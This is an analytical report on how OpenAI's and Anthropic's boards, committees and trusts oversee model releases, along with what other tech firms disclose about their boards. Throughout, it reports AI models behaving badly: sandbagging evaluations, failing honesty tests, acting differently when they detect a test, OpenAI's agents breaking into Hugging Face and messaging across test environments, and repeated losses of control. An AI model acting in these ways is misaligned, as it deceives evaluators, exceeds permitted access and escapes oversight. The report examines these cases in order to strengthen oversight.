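Suppose the testers find that a model is just short of High in biology. The SAG accepts the result and recommends no extra safeguards, and leadership agrees. An SSC member who has seen only the conclusion learns that the model is below the threshold. Somebody like Kolter might also want to know how hard the testers tried, and whether the model might have been underperforming on purpose, which the framework calls "sandbagging". Under the framework, staff should use tests that overcome sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Whether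 they succeeded is a technical judgement that a summary can easily hide.

The framework is also out of date. This version dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI still hadn't updated it, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The framework doesn't mention the two companies or the SSC's power to halt a model that has passed every threshold, so anyone who relied on it alone would underestimate the committee.

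In May 2026, OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI says the two documents together describe what it does, and that it will keep using and developing the older one for the most serious risks. California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the newer policy, but the campaign Not For Private Gain calls that policy weaker because it largely covers models deployed outside the company and doesn't give the SAG the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If that reading is right, state law does little to enforce the second step of the procedure.

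### Approval or override

The SSC can override a decision to release a model, but it has the final say only when it chooses to intervene. Press accounts can make it sound as though it has the final say on every model. The Decoder, for instance, credited it in 2024 with "broad powers", including the ability to delay releases.

Go back to Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, which plans to release a model on Thursday. Its safety committee has the papers on Monday, two members are travelling, and by Thursday morning nobody has replied. If the model goes out, the committee has override power. If the model waits, it has approval power. OpenAI's published documents give different impressions of what would happen there:

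| Document | The SSC's role | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, May 2024 | Recommends measures to the full board | None, only advice |
| Announcement, September 2024 | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" | Override, perhaps shared |
| *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Oversees leadership's decisions | Oversight, with no consent required |
| California memorandum, October 2025 | Has "an effective approval right" and can halt a release | Override, and perhaps approval |

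OpenAI's most recent description, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), is close to the *Preparedness Framework*'s. It says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the SSC oversees them. "May" is a weak word for a step that the framework presents as routine, and the SSC could oversee a determination without its consent being required.

The case for approval power rests mainly on three words in the memorandum. "Effective" could mean that the right works in practice, or that it amounts to approval without being called that. The memorandum adds that the right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the published practice at that time was for leadership to decide and the SSC to oversee. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the contract preserved an override, and the state's lawyers could reply that nobody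 describes a mere right to object as an approval right. The text of the contract would probably settle the question.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence of what happens in practice. He testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

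If OpenAI does hold every major model until the SSC has completed a final review, the committee has something close to approval power by custom, because it can delay a release by not finishing its review. But Kolter spoke of *requesting* delays, and a body that must approve each model could simply withhold its approval. The phrase "sort of formally" also suggests that the procedure is looser than the memorandum implies.

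On the public evidence, the SSC clearly has override power. It may also have approval power, but outsiders can't confirm that. Any approval power would rest on custom, so a new chief executive could stop waiting for the final review without amending the *Preparedness Framework*.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had offered, and withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

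GPT-6 Astra was the harder case for OpenAI's procedure. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the release two days later. Some cybersecurity customers got access first, with other paying customers to follow, and users on the free and cheapest plans got none, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that at this level of capability "safety has to become our top priority".

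The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the April 2025 version doesn't specify any. OpenAI announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and it slowed its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The campaign Not For Private Gain lists measures that OpenAI applied to Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and extra monitoring. The campaign objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures "at the moment of need".

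Improvised safeguards can be good, and OpenAI could hardly have written detailed standards in early 2025 for a model it had not yet imagined. But without a standard to check the model against, somebody has to judge whether this particular set of measures is enough, and a board would want its own specialists for that. The SSC seems to have had only one AI safety specialist at the time, since Not For Private Gain, written after the announcement of 1 September, still found no second Foundation-only director. Christiano joined too late to take part.

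What the SSC did about Astra is unclear. It was presumably briefed, because OpenAI has promised since 2024 to brief it on every major release. It may have demanded some of the safeguards, asked for the staged release, or approved management's plan unchanged. The model was released, so the committee didn't use its power to halt it, but the members may have been satisfied by the evidence or had too little of it to object.

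At the end of September, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays a CNBC report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

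An executive gave that explanation, and it is consistent with management having made the decision itself. In that case, the procedure stopped at the third step or earlier, and the SSC had nothing to override. But the committee may have played a larger part than anyone has said. Kolter's testimony suggests that it often slows a release by asking questions, and questions about the honesty tests could have persuaded management to withdraw the model before the committee had to use a formal power. GPT-6.1 Astra can't have been one of Kolter's two formal requests, because he testified in May.

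Honesty is not one of the three Tracked Categories. The framework lists deception aimed at undermining safeguards as a subject for research, but a model doesn't cross a threshold by misleading users about its work. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore close to the case the attorneys general had in mind when they allowed the SSC to halt a model that crosses no threshold. OpenAI's decision to stop it is encouraging, but it would be more useful to know whether OpenAI would have done so under less scrutiny. When it stopped the model, the company had already paused some of its training after a series of security incidents, and Altman had endorsed a call from Anthropic executives to slow development. OpenAI had also added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its line-up the week before, so it still had new products without Astra.

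In both decisions, management and the committee apparently wanted the same outcome, or at least neither publicly opposed the other. The difference between approval power and override power is visible only when executives want to release a model and the committee has doubts. The two delays that Kolter described were probably such cases, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, what the concerns were or how long the delays lasted.

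### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as complying with the condition on halting releases, and calls it encouraging that the SSC has used its powers. But it objects that outsiders can't tell how far those powers extend or how well the committee uses them. It has asked OpenAI to publish the contract and the September 2024 resolution, explain what counts as a safety or security decision, and disclose when the committee has delayed a model. It also wants to know whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee's contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public.

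These are modest requests. OpenAI might have good reasons to keep the details of a test secret, particularly one about hacking, but disclosing a clause that defines a committee's powers seems less likely to help a competitor or a criminal.

A more basic criticism is that the Foundation gains financially if the Group grows. It owned about 26 per cent of the Group after the restructuring, a stake then worth some $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that this deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, and might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. The rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to prevent this. But the Foundation spends its money on that same mission, so a committee member could sincerely believe that a richer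 Foundation would do more good. The worry is reasonable, though this incentive probably influences directors less than their ties to the commercial company do, because no director personally gains from the warrant.

As the previous section mentioned, the SSC's members are part-time, and nobody outside has found evidence of dedicated staff for overseeing the company. If the committee has no staff, the Foundation could ask the Group for engineers. California's memorandum requires the Group to give the Foundation the personnel and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what is reasonable. But these engineers would be borrowed from the company under review and would have careers to return to there, so the Foundation might do better to hire a few people of its own.

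Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support in his testimony at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain considers this a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation, since the SSC is one of the Foundation's committees. The campaign may be reading too much into one answer. The question was about safety research, which the campaign itself accepts the nonprofit is not designed to do, and a company's own engineers also have to make its models safe. Still, Taylor's description was odd, because the nonprofit board he chairs has the power to stop the release of any model the company makes.

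The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is the most serious evidence against the arrangement. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them, and no release was involved. The Safety and Security Committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so its authority covered the tests. But its best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped. The members would have had to know about the tests and demand changes to them weeks before anyone was due to brief them on a launch.

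They could not have learned about the attack from management at first, because management didn't know about it for about a week. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. There had been earlier warnings, however. In May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed that agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, though it didn't grasp the significance. It is unknown whether anyone told the SSC. As chair, Kolter is entitled to whatever safety information the commercial board receives, but that doesn't help if the board isn't told either. McCauley's complaint about the old board could largely apply to the new committee too.

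OpenAI's answers are mostly about its conduct, and it has explained little about the committee's powers. It said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to the committee, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment met one of the critics' main demands within weeks. OpenAI has also published a detailed technical report on the attack, along with an investigation by outside researchers. This was considerable disclosure for a company that was preparing to sell shares.

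On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own policies, and gave investigators little beyond public material. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that the company has strengthened its safeguards, and that it has worked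 constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to do so.

Pusateri has a point about the other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the attorney general suing OpenAI agreed to its restructuring a year earlier on the understanding that the SSC would oversee this kind of risk. If the case proceeds, the state will have good reason to demand the committee's records, which might show how many of the 80 incidents its members had heard about.

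## Anthropic's trust, board and prospectus

OpenAI's safety committee can step in after management has decided to release a model. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the main outside check comes much earlier, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board. The trust has no financial stake in the company. The directors oversee the executives, who normally decide what to release, so the trustees' influence over most releases depends on which directors they have elected and whether they can replace them.

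Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, like the company that sells OpenAI's models. Outsiders know more about how Anthropic divides power because it has already sold shares to the public. It filed a preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026 and later revised it. The final version is dated 18 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day.

### How the trust fills the board

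The trust has places for five trustees. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with Anthropic, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports. Shareholders have no vote on the choice. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

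The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors but pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary business. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the number of these directors was to rise as the company reached time and funding milestones. These directors became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, took the seventh seat on the board.

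The trust does not seem to have full control over that majority. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three directors by itself, and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics compiled its article by machine from a CTV News report, so it is a poor source for such an important detail. However, Sharma's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, which draws on the proposed charter, also mentions additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats.

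Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Somewhat perversely, an independent trust's control of most of the board means that an executive may help decide who gets the seat that could break a tie.

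Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, has ignored alarming test results and should go. They can't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can replace their own three directors with people who agree with them, but that gives them only three of seven votes, so they also need the seventh director. If that director supports Amodei, the trustees can't remove that person without the nominating committee's consent.

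Most disagreements would never get that far, and a chief executive would probably listen to a trust that could replace three of his directors in a day. But if Head Topics is right about the details, the trust needs the seventh director's vote to form a majority against the founders' wishes.

### The founders' 50.1 per cent

Anthropic's seven founders, who all left OpenAI in 2020, have set up a company called Founder LLC to hold another special share, the single Class F share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders directs those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined.

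Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes five classes of share in all:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on ordinary matters | Yes |
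| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Google and Amazon, two of the companies with the most invested in Anthropic, hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and went through the prospectus for his newsletter, thezvi, points out that the founders' percentage stays the same even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

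This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to release a model early, but it does much less to protect the public from a mistake by the founders. The founders also hold Class A shares. Financial Express puts their holdings at roughly 240 million each, including some options and other rights, which is worth about $20 billion per founder at the offer price of $83. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but they have money at stake, which the trustees were not supposed to have.

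The founders' control will end once most of them have gone. The Class F share then disappears, and the board divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks this will happen well after the point at which Anthropic itself forecasts that AI will be powerful enough to transform the world. If so, the founders will still hold the Class F share during the years when the trust would be most useful.

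### Changing the trust and enforcing it

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

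Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, which answers the complaint about secrecy, but the worry about power remains. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would vote with their Class E shares, which depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. These accounts are compatible, because a hostile investor would find it very hard to remove the trust, while the people who work at Anthropic could do it if they were united.

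Anthropic's employees might well unite in a crisis, as OpenAI's did when they revolted against Altman's dismissal, and in such a revolt they could have formal votes. Weighting those votes by charitable pledges presumably favours people who care about the mission, although OpenAI's staff probably thought they were defending their company's mission too.

Outsiders would also find it hard to make the trust follow its own rules. Sharma explains that an investor or group suing to enforce the agreement must have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep it until the case ends. The founders' Class F share doesn't count towards the total, but at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, the stake would still cost many tens of billions of dollars. The voting trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the Class F share can enforce the agreement without meeting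 that threshold. In practice, enforcement will depend mostly on the trustees and on the people the trust exists to check. Shareholders keep their other legal remedies.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it first published in September 2023. The policy and the prospectus both bear on releases, and Sharma describes what each contributes. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

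1. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.
2. Anthropic assesses the risks and plans its safeguards. It may decide to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final determination. They decide whether the risk assessments are adequate and whether the plans for development or deployment that follow from them are too.
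4. In one kind of case, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, the document that sets out the assessment. They must do so when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic's models adding relatively little to risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose.

The fourth step gives the board and the trust approval power, but only over Risk Reports that rest on this comparison. For example, Anthropic might find that a new model could help a moderately skilled person make a pathogen, and that the model's safeguards stop most but not all attempts. If two competitors already sold models that were nearly as helpful, Anthropic's executives could argue that holding the model back would hardly make anyone safer, but they would need both bodies to approve the report.

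But they might argue that the safeguards are good enough whatever competitors do. On Sharma's account of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then decide the matter themselves, so an executive in a hurry would have a reason to prefer that argument. Somebody also has to judge whether a case relies "heavily" on the comparison, which is a matter of degree. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would resolve a dispute between management, the board and the trust.

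Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier said of deferring to the board, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate". Frazier knows the filing fairly well, having discussed it with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast Lawfare published nine days before the listing. His remark is right about ordinary releases, for which the RSP names two executives. But it is too broad if he also meant the RSP, because the policy contains an explicit mandate for the comparative cases.

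The board's safety and risk committee doesn't obviously fill the gap. It has two members, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. According to Sharma's summary of the prospectus, the committee helps oversee model safety and security, which could mean anything from reading a quarterly report to questioning engineers about a test. Neither Sharma nor Reuters mentions a power to delay a release, which OpenAI's committee has in writing. If Anthropic's committee has that power, it belongs in the committee's charter, and outsiders would find it very useful to see the clause.

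A committee of two is also rather small for this. If Narasimhan wanted more testing and Liddell was satisfied, there would be no majority, and the question would presumably go to the full board, where two of the founders sit. Either member could also take concerns to the board without a deadlock. The board could then order a delay, but the procedure for ordinary releases has no regular step for doing so.

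Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Mythos, from general release in the spring of 2026 and gave access only to selected users. The founders' letter in the prospectus describes this as "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", as quoted by Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will sometimes put safety ahead of sales, but weaker evidence about the board or the trust, since nobody has suggested that either had to insist on it.

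Anthropic could also afford another delay. Sharma recommends that boards ask what a 90-day delay would do to the company's finances before they approve a launch, because nobody will use a safeguard that would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. It could lose a quarter's revenue and survive comfortably. The longer-term pressure is greater, since Anthropic has promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. It needs to keep selling better models to pay for that.

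Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation (PBC) should give its directors some legal cover if they choose to wait. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cites a July 2026 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court held that directors of ordinary companies must concentrate on stockholders' wealth, but confirmed that a PBC's directors have a wider duty. An Anthropic director could therefore vote for an expensive delay without having to pretend that it would eventually pay off, but only if the question reaches the board.

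### What Anthropic's directors know

Now that Anthropic has registered shares, it has to explain what qualifies each of its directors, but not what the board lacks. Press coverage of the prospectus has mostly been about votes and money. When Anthropic and the trust announced some of the appointments, they gave reasons, which help show what the trustees were looking for.

The trust chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his "commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, and had served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Anthropic stressed Narasimhan's experience in medicine. He is a physician-scientist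 who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic thought every day about getting powerful new technology to people "safely and at scale", and that he had been doing so for years.

R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) counts Hastings, Narasimhan and Jay Kreps, who runs the data-software company Confluent, as directors whom Anthropic had publicly credited to the trust. It had to leave the fourth open. Liddell is the likeliest, since the others are two founders and Yasmin Razavi, whom Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for The Information, lists under the investment firm Spark Capital. On that assumption, the board looks like this, with an asterisk where the entry rests on inference:

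| Director | Background | Who chose the director | Known role on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI research, chief executive | Other stockholders* | None beyond his seat |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Other stockholders* | Chair, nominating committee |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investment | Other stockholders* | None beyond her seat |
| Jay Kreps | Data software | Trust | None beyond his seat |
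| Reed Hastings | Streaming, philanthropy | Trust | Lead independent director |
| Vas Narasimhan | Medicine, drug development | Trust | Safety and risk committee |
| Chris Liddell | Government | Trust* | Safety and risk committee |

Most of the board's directors are independent, and Financial Express reports that the audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. The only AI researcher in the table is the chief executive, whose decisions the other directors are there to check. At OpenAI, by contrast, two outside specialists sit on the safety committee but have no vote on the commercial board. Judging by their public careers, neither Liddell nor any of the directors credited to the trust has worked in AI safety.

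For the trust itself, Anthropic has published something close to a statement of target skills. It says that the trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The list is short and doesn't specify how much of each is enough, but outsiders can at least compare it with the trustees. In October 2026 there were four:

- Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. He fits social enterprise.
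- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and fits national security.
- Ben Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2008 and has a Nobel Prize in economics. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July. He fits public policy.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He joined in October and is harder to place.

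None of the trust's four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. The first five included a clear specialist in the field, Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's safety committee.

The fifth seat has been empty since August. It was last held by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI models. He left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust therefore lost perhaps its most experienced member on AI policy to the company it oversees. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does little to protect trustees' independence if they can leave for senior jobs at the company. The trust could easily address this by requiring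 them to wait a year or two before taking such a job.

### Governance experience or AI safety expertise

Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Judging by the trustees' records, he is right, but people disagree about whether this is a fault.

Anthropic and the trust chair have explained their choices appointment by appointment. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah, who thought AI's growing role in competition between nations called for trustees who understood it. Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. These are sensible reasons if the trustees' main job is to ask whether Anthropic is good for the world, which is a much wider question than whether one model is safe. Anthropic also employs many people who understand its models, and fewer with Bernanke's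 experience of running a central bank.

There is a good argument for outsiders, too. Sarah Kreps, who heads Cornell's Tech Policy Institute and is not the director listed above, told CTV News that Silicon Valley has echo chambers whose leaders truly believe their work benefits humanity. Someone immersed in one might not ask the right questions. A trust of five alignment researchers who had all known the founders for a decade would have this problem. Gadinis adds that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew about the trouble long before outsiders did. Detecting such concealment takes suspicion and persistence more than knowledge of neural networks.

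Narasimhan's experience with medicines is probably the most relevant experience Anthropic has added to its board. The head of a drug company knows that a trial can be designed to make a product look better than it is, and that some harms appear only after millions of people have used it. He will also be used to stopping expensive projects because of a bad result. This experience would be very useful on a safety committee.

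The comparison with medicine fails in two places, however. First, a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale, based on evidence the company submits. Narasimhan has spent his career on the applicant's side of that process, and Anthropic's release procedure has no equivalent of the regulator. Second, unlike a drug, a model can detect that it is being tested. According to Gadinis, Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they did so. A clean result might then mean that the model is safe or that it detected the test, and a director wouldn't learn how to distinguish the two from experience with clinical trials.

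Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, also brings something of a commercial tie. Anthropic launched products for life sciences and healthcare in the months before he joined, and drugmakers are among its biggest customers. The trust may have chosen him for his safety record, and Anthropic's managers may have valued his contacts just as much. He is also one of the safety committee's two members while working full-time as a chief executive.

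Stubbs is a more interesting test of the disagreement. He is best known for helping discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which surprised most of his field. Daniela Amodei cited his record of following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom". He has also written about how to make AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. With this background, he should be good at telling whether a measurement, including a safety test, supports the conclusion drawn from it, so he would be a strong candidate to question Anthropic's evaluators. But he would still have to learn the known ways of fooling an evaluation and which of the company's assurances specialists already doubt.

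This would matter less if the trust only chose directors. Generalists can hire specialists, and trustees with good judgement could have put two or three safety researchers on the board, though so far they have chosen executives and a former official. But the RSP also gives the trust a technical job. In the pathogen example, the trustees would need to know how dangerous Anthropic's model is, how dangerous the competitors' models are, and whether the risk from those competitors really is unavoidable. Fontaine or Bernanke might answer the last question better than any engineer. They would need a specialist to answer the first two without relying on the people asking for their approval.

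Anthropic's plans add to the case for directors with AI expertise. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the core of the business. Gadinis points to warnings in the prospectus that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that the company may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A competent generalist director can ask which deployments go unmonitored and who reads the code Claude writes, but may not recognize an inadequate answer.

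The trustees also have to think about labour markets, wars and whether the founders are keeping their word, so any critic who wants the whole trust to be a safety body is asking for too much. One or two safety specialists among the five trustees would probably be enough, with at least one more on the board's safety and risk committee. The trust's rule against holding Anthropic shares will exclude some of the best candidates, but Christiano's time as a trustee suggests it won't exclude all of them. With a seat vacant in October, the trustees could appoint a safety specialist without asking anybody to leave.

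## What Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX disclose about their boards

Anthropic began filing a listed company's documents only in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also build AI models and have published proxy statements for years, so their filings are a good guide to what companies disclose under the ordinary rules. Readers learn a fair amount about the directors' careers, but very little about whether anyone on the board could judge a safety test.

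### How the companies describe their directors' skills

Amazon discloses the most. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) includes a matrix showing which of ten skills each of its eleven nominees has, with a total for each skill. Amazon lists eight nominees under "Emerging Technology & Innovation", which it defines as expertise for overseeing its technological opportunities and risks, "including cloud-based services, AI, cybersecurity, and devices". It lists nine under risk management, which also includes cybersecurity.

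Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not provide a table of this kind. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes five types of experience that the company values across its ten nominees: technology and innovation, finance, global business, nonprofit boards, and leadership. The description mentions AI only to say that technologists help the board understand the company's "AI-first strategy". Each biography ends with a few lines on the director's skills, and six of the ten include some version of "in-depth knowledge of the technology sector".

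These lines can also omit a director's most useful expertise. Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, runs a laboratory at Caltech that engineers proteins and designs enzymes, partly with AI. She may be better placed than any other director at these companies to judge a test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous biological agent. But the skills Alphabet lists for her are managing a research group, co-chairing a council of presidential science advisers, and a "global business perspective" from serving on other boards. A reader who searched these lines for biology would find no director at Alphabet.

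The board summary in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) is even vaguer. It describes the twelve nominees as collectively having "distinguished leadership, CEO insights, global reach, industry experience, and governance expertise", which could equally describe a board in many other industries. Later sections give more detail. The nominees include the heads of the payments company Stripe, the delivery company DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Several have built software companies, but none of the outside directors works mainly in AI research, AI safety or security.

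| | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of disclosure | Five categories for the whole board, then biographies | Matrix of ten skills by named director, and biographies | Five headings in the board summary, then more detail on each nominee |
| Where AI appears | In the description of "Technology & Innovation" | One of four examples under "Emerging Technology & Innovation" | No heading in the summary |
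| Security skills | No category | Cybersecurity, inside two wider categories | No heading in the summary |
| AI safety skills | No category | No category | No heading in the summary |
| Target skills | General criteria only | General criteria only | None in the summary |
| Who oversees AI | The full board, with committees covering particular kinds of risk | Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | The full board for strategy, the audit & privacy committee for AI data |

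Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, must follow the same federal rule on disclosing directors' qualifications. They could comply without publishing a skills matrix, listing AI expertise separately from other technology expertise, or mentioning safety.

Neither Amazon nor Alphabet names a skill that its board lacks. Amazon tells shareholders that its board has "the appropriate mix of skills". Its nominating committee's criteria for candidates include "Internet savvy" but don't mention AI. Alphabet's directors fill in a questionnaire every year about the board, its committees and one another, and the board receives a summary of the results. Alphabet doesn't disclose those results to shareholders.

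### What a tick under "technology" covers

Wendell Weeks is one of the eight Amazon directors with a tick for emerging technology. He has run Corning, which makes glass and ceramics, since 2005, and holds 47 US patents. Amazon stresses his experience of invention and manufacturing, and he clearly knows a lot about new technology.

Suppose Amazon tests whether a new model could help an amateur break into a waterworks' control system. The model succeeds in three of 200 attempts, or 1.5 per cent. The company's threshold for extra safeguards is 5 per cent, so management proposes to release the model. Weeks would probably ask some of the right questions, because industrial research also involves small samples and convenient thresholds. He might ask whether the team chose the 5 per cent threshold before it saw the result, and how large the margin of error is. With so few successes, the true rate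 could plausibly be above 4 per cent.

Other questions depend on knowing how language models behave. Testers can often raise a model's success rate by giving it better tools and more time, so a score of 1.5 per cent may reflect how hard they tried. The model may also have failed because it refused to help, and an attacker who got around the refusals would then do much better. Or it may have detected the test and performed below its ability. Any of these could make the real danger several times greater than the report suggests, and a specialist would probably raise all of them quickly.

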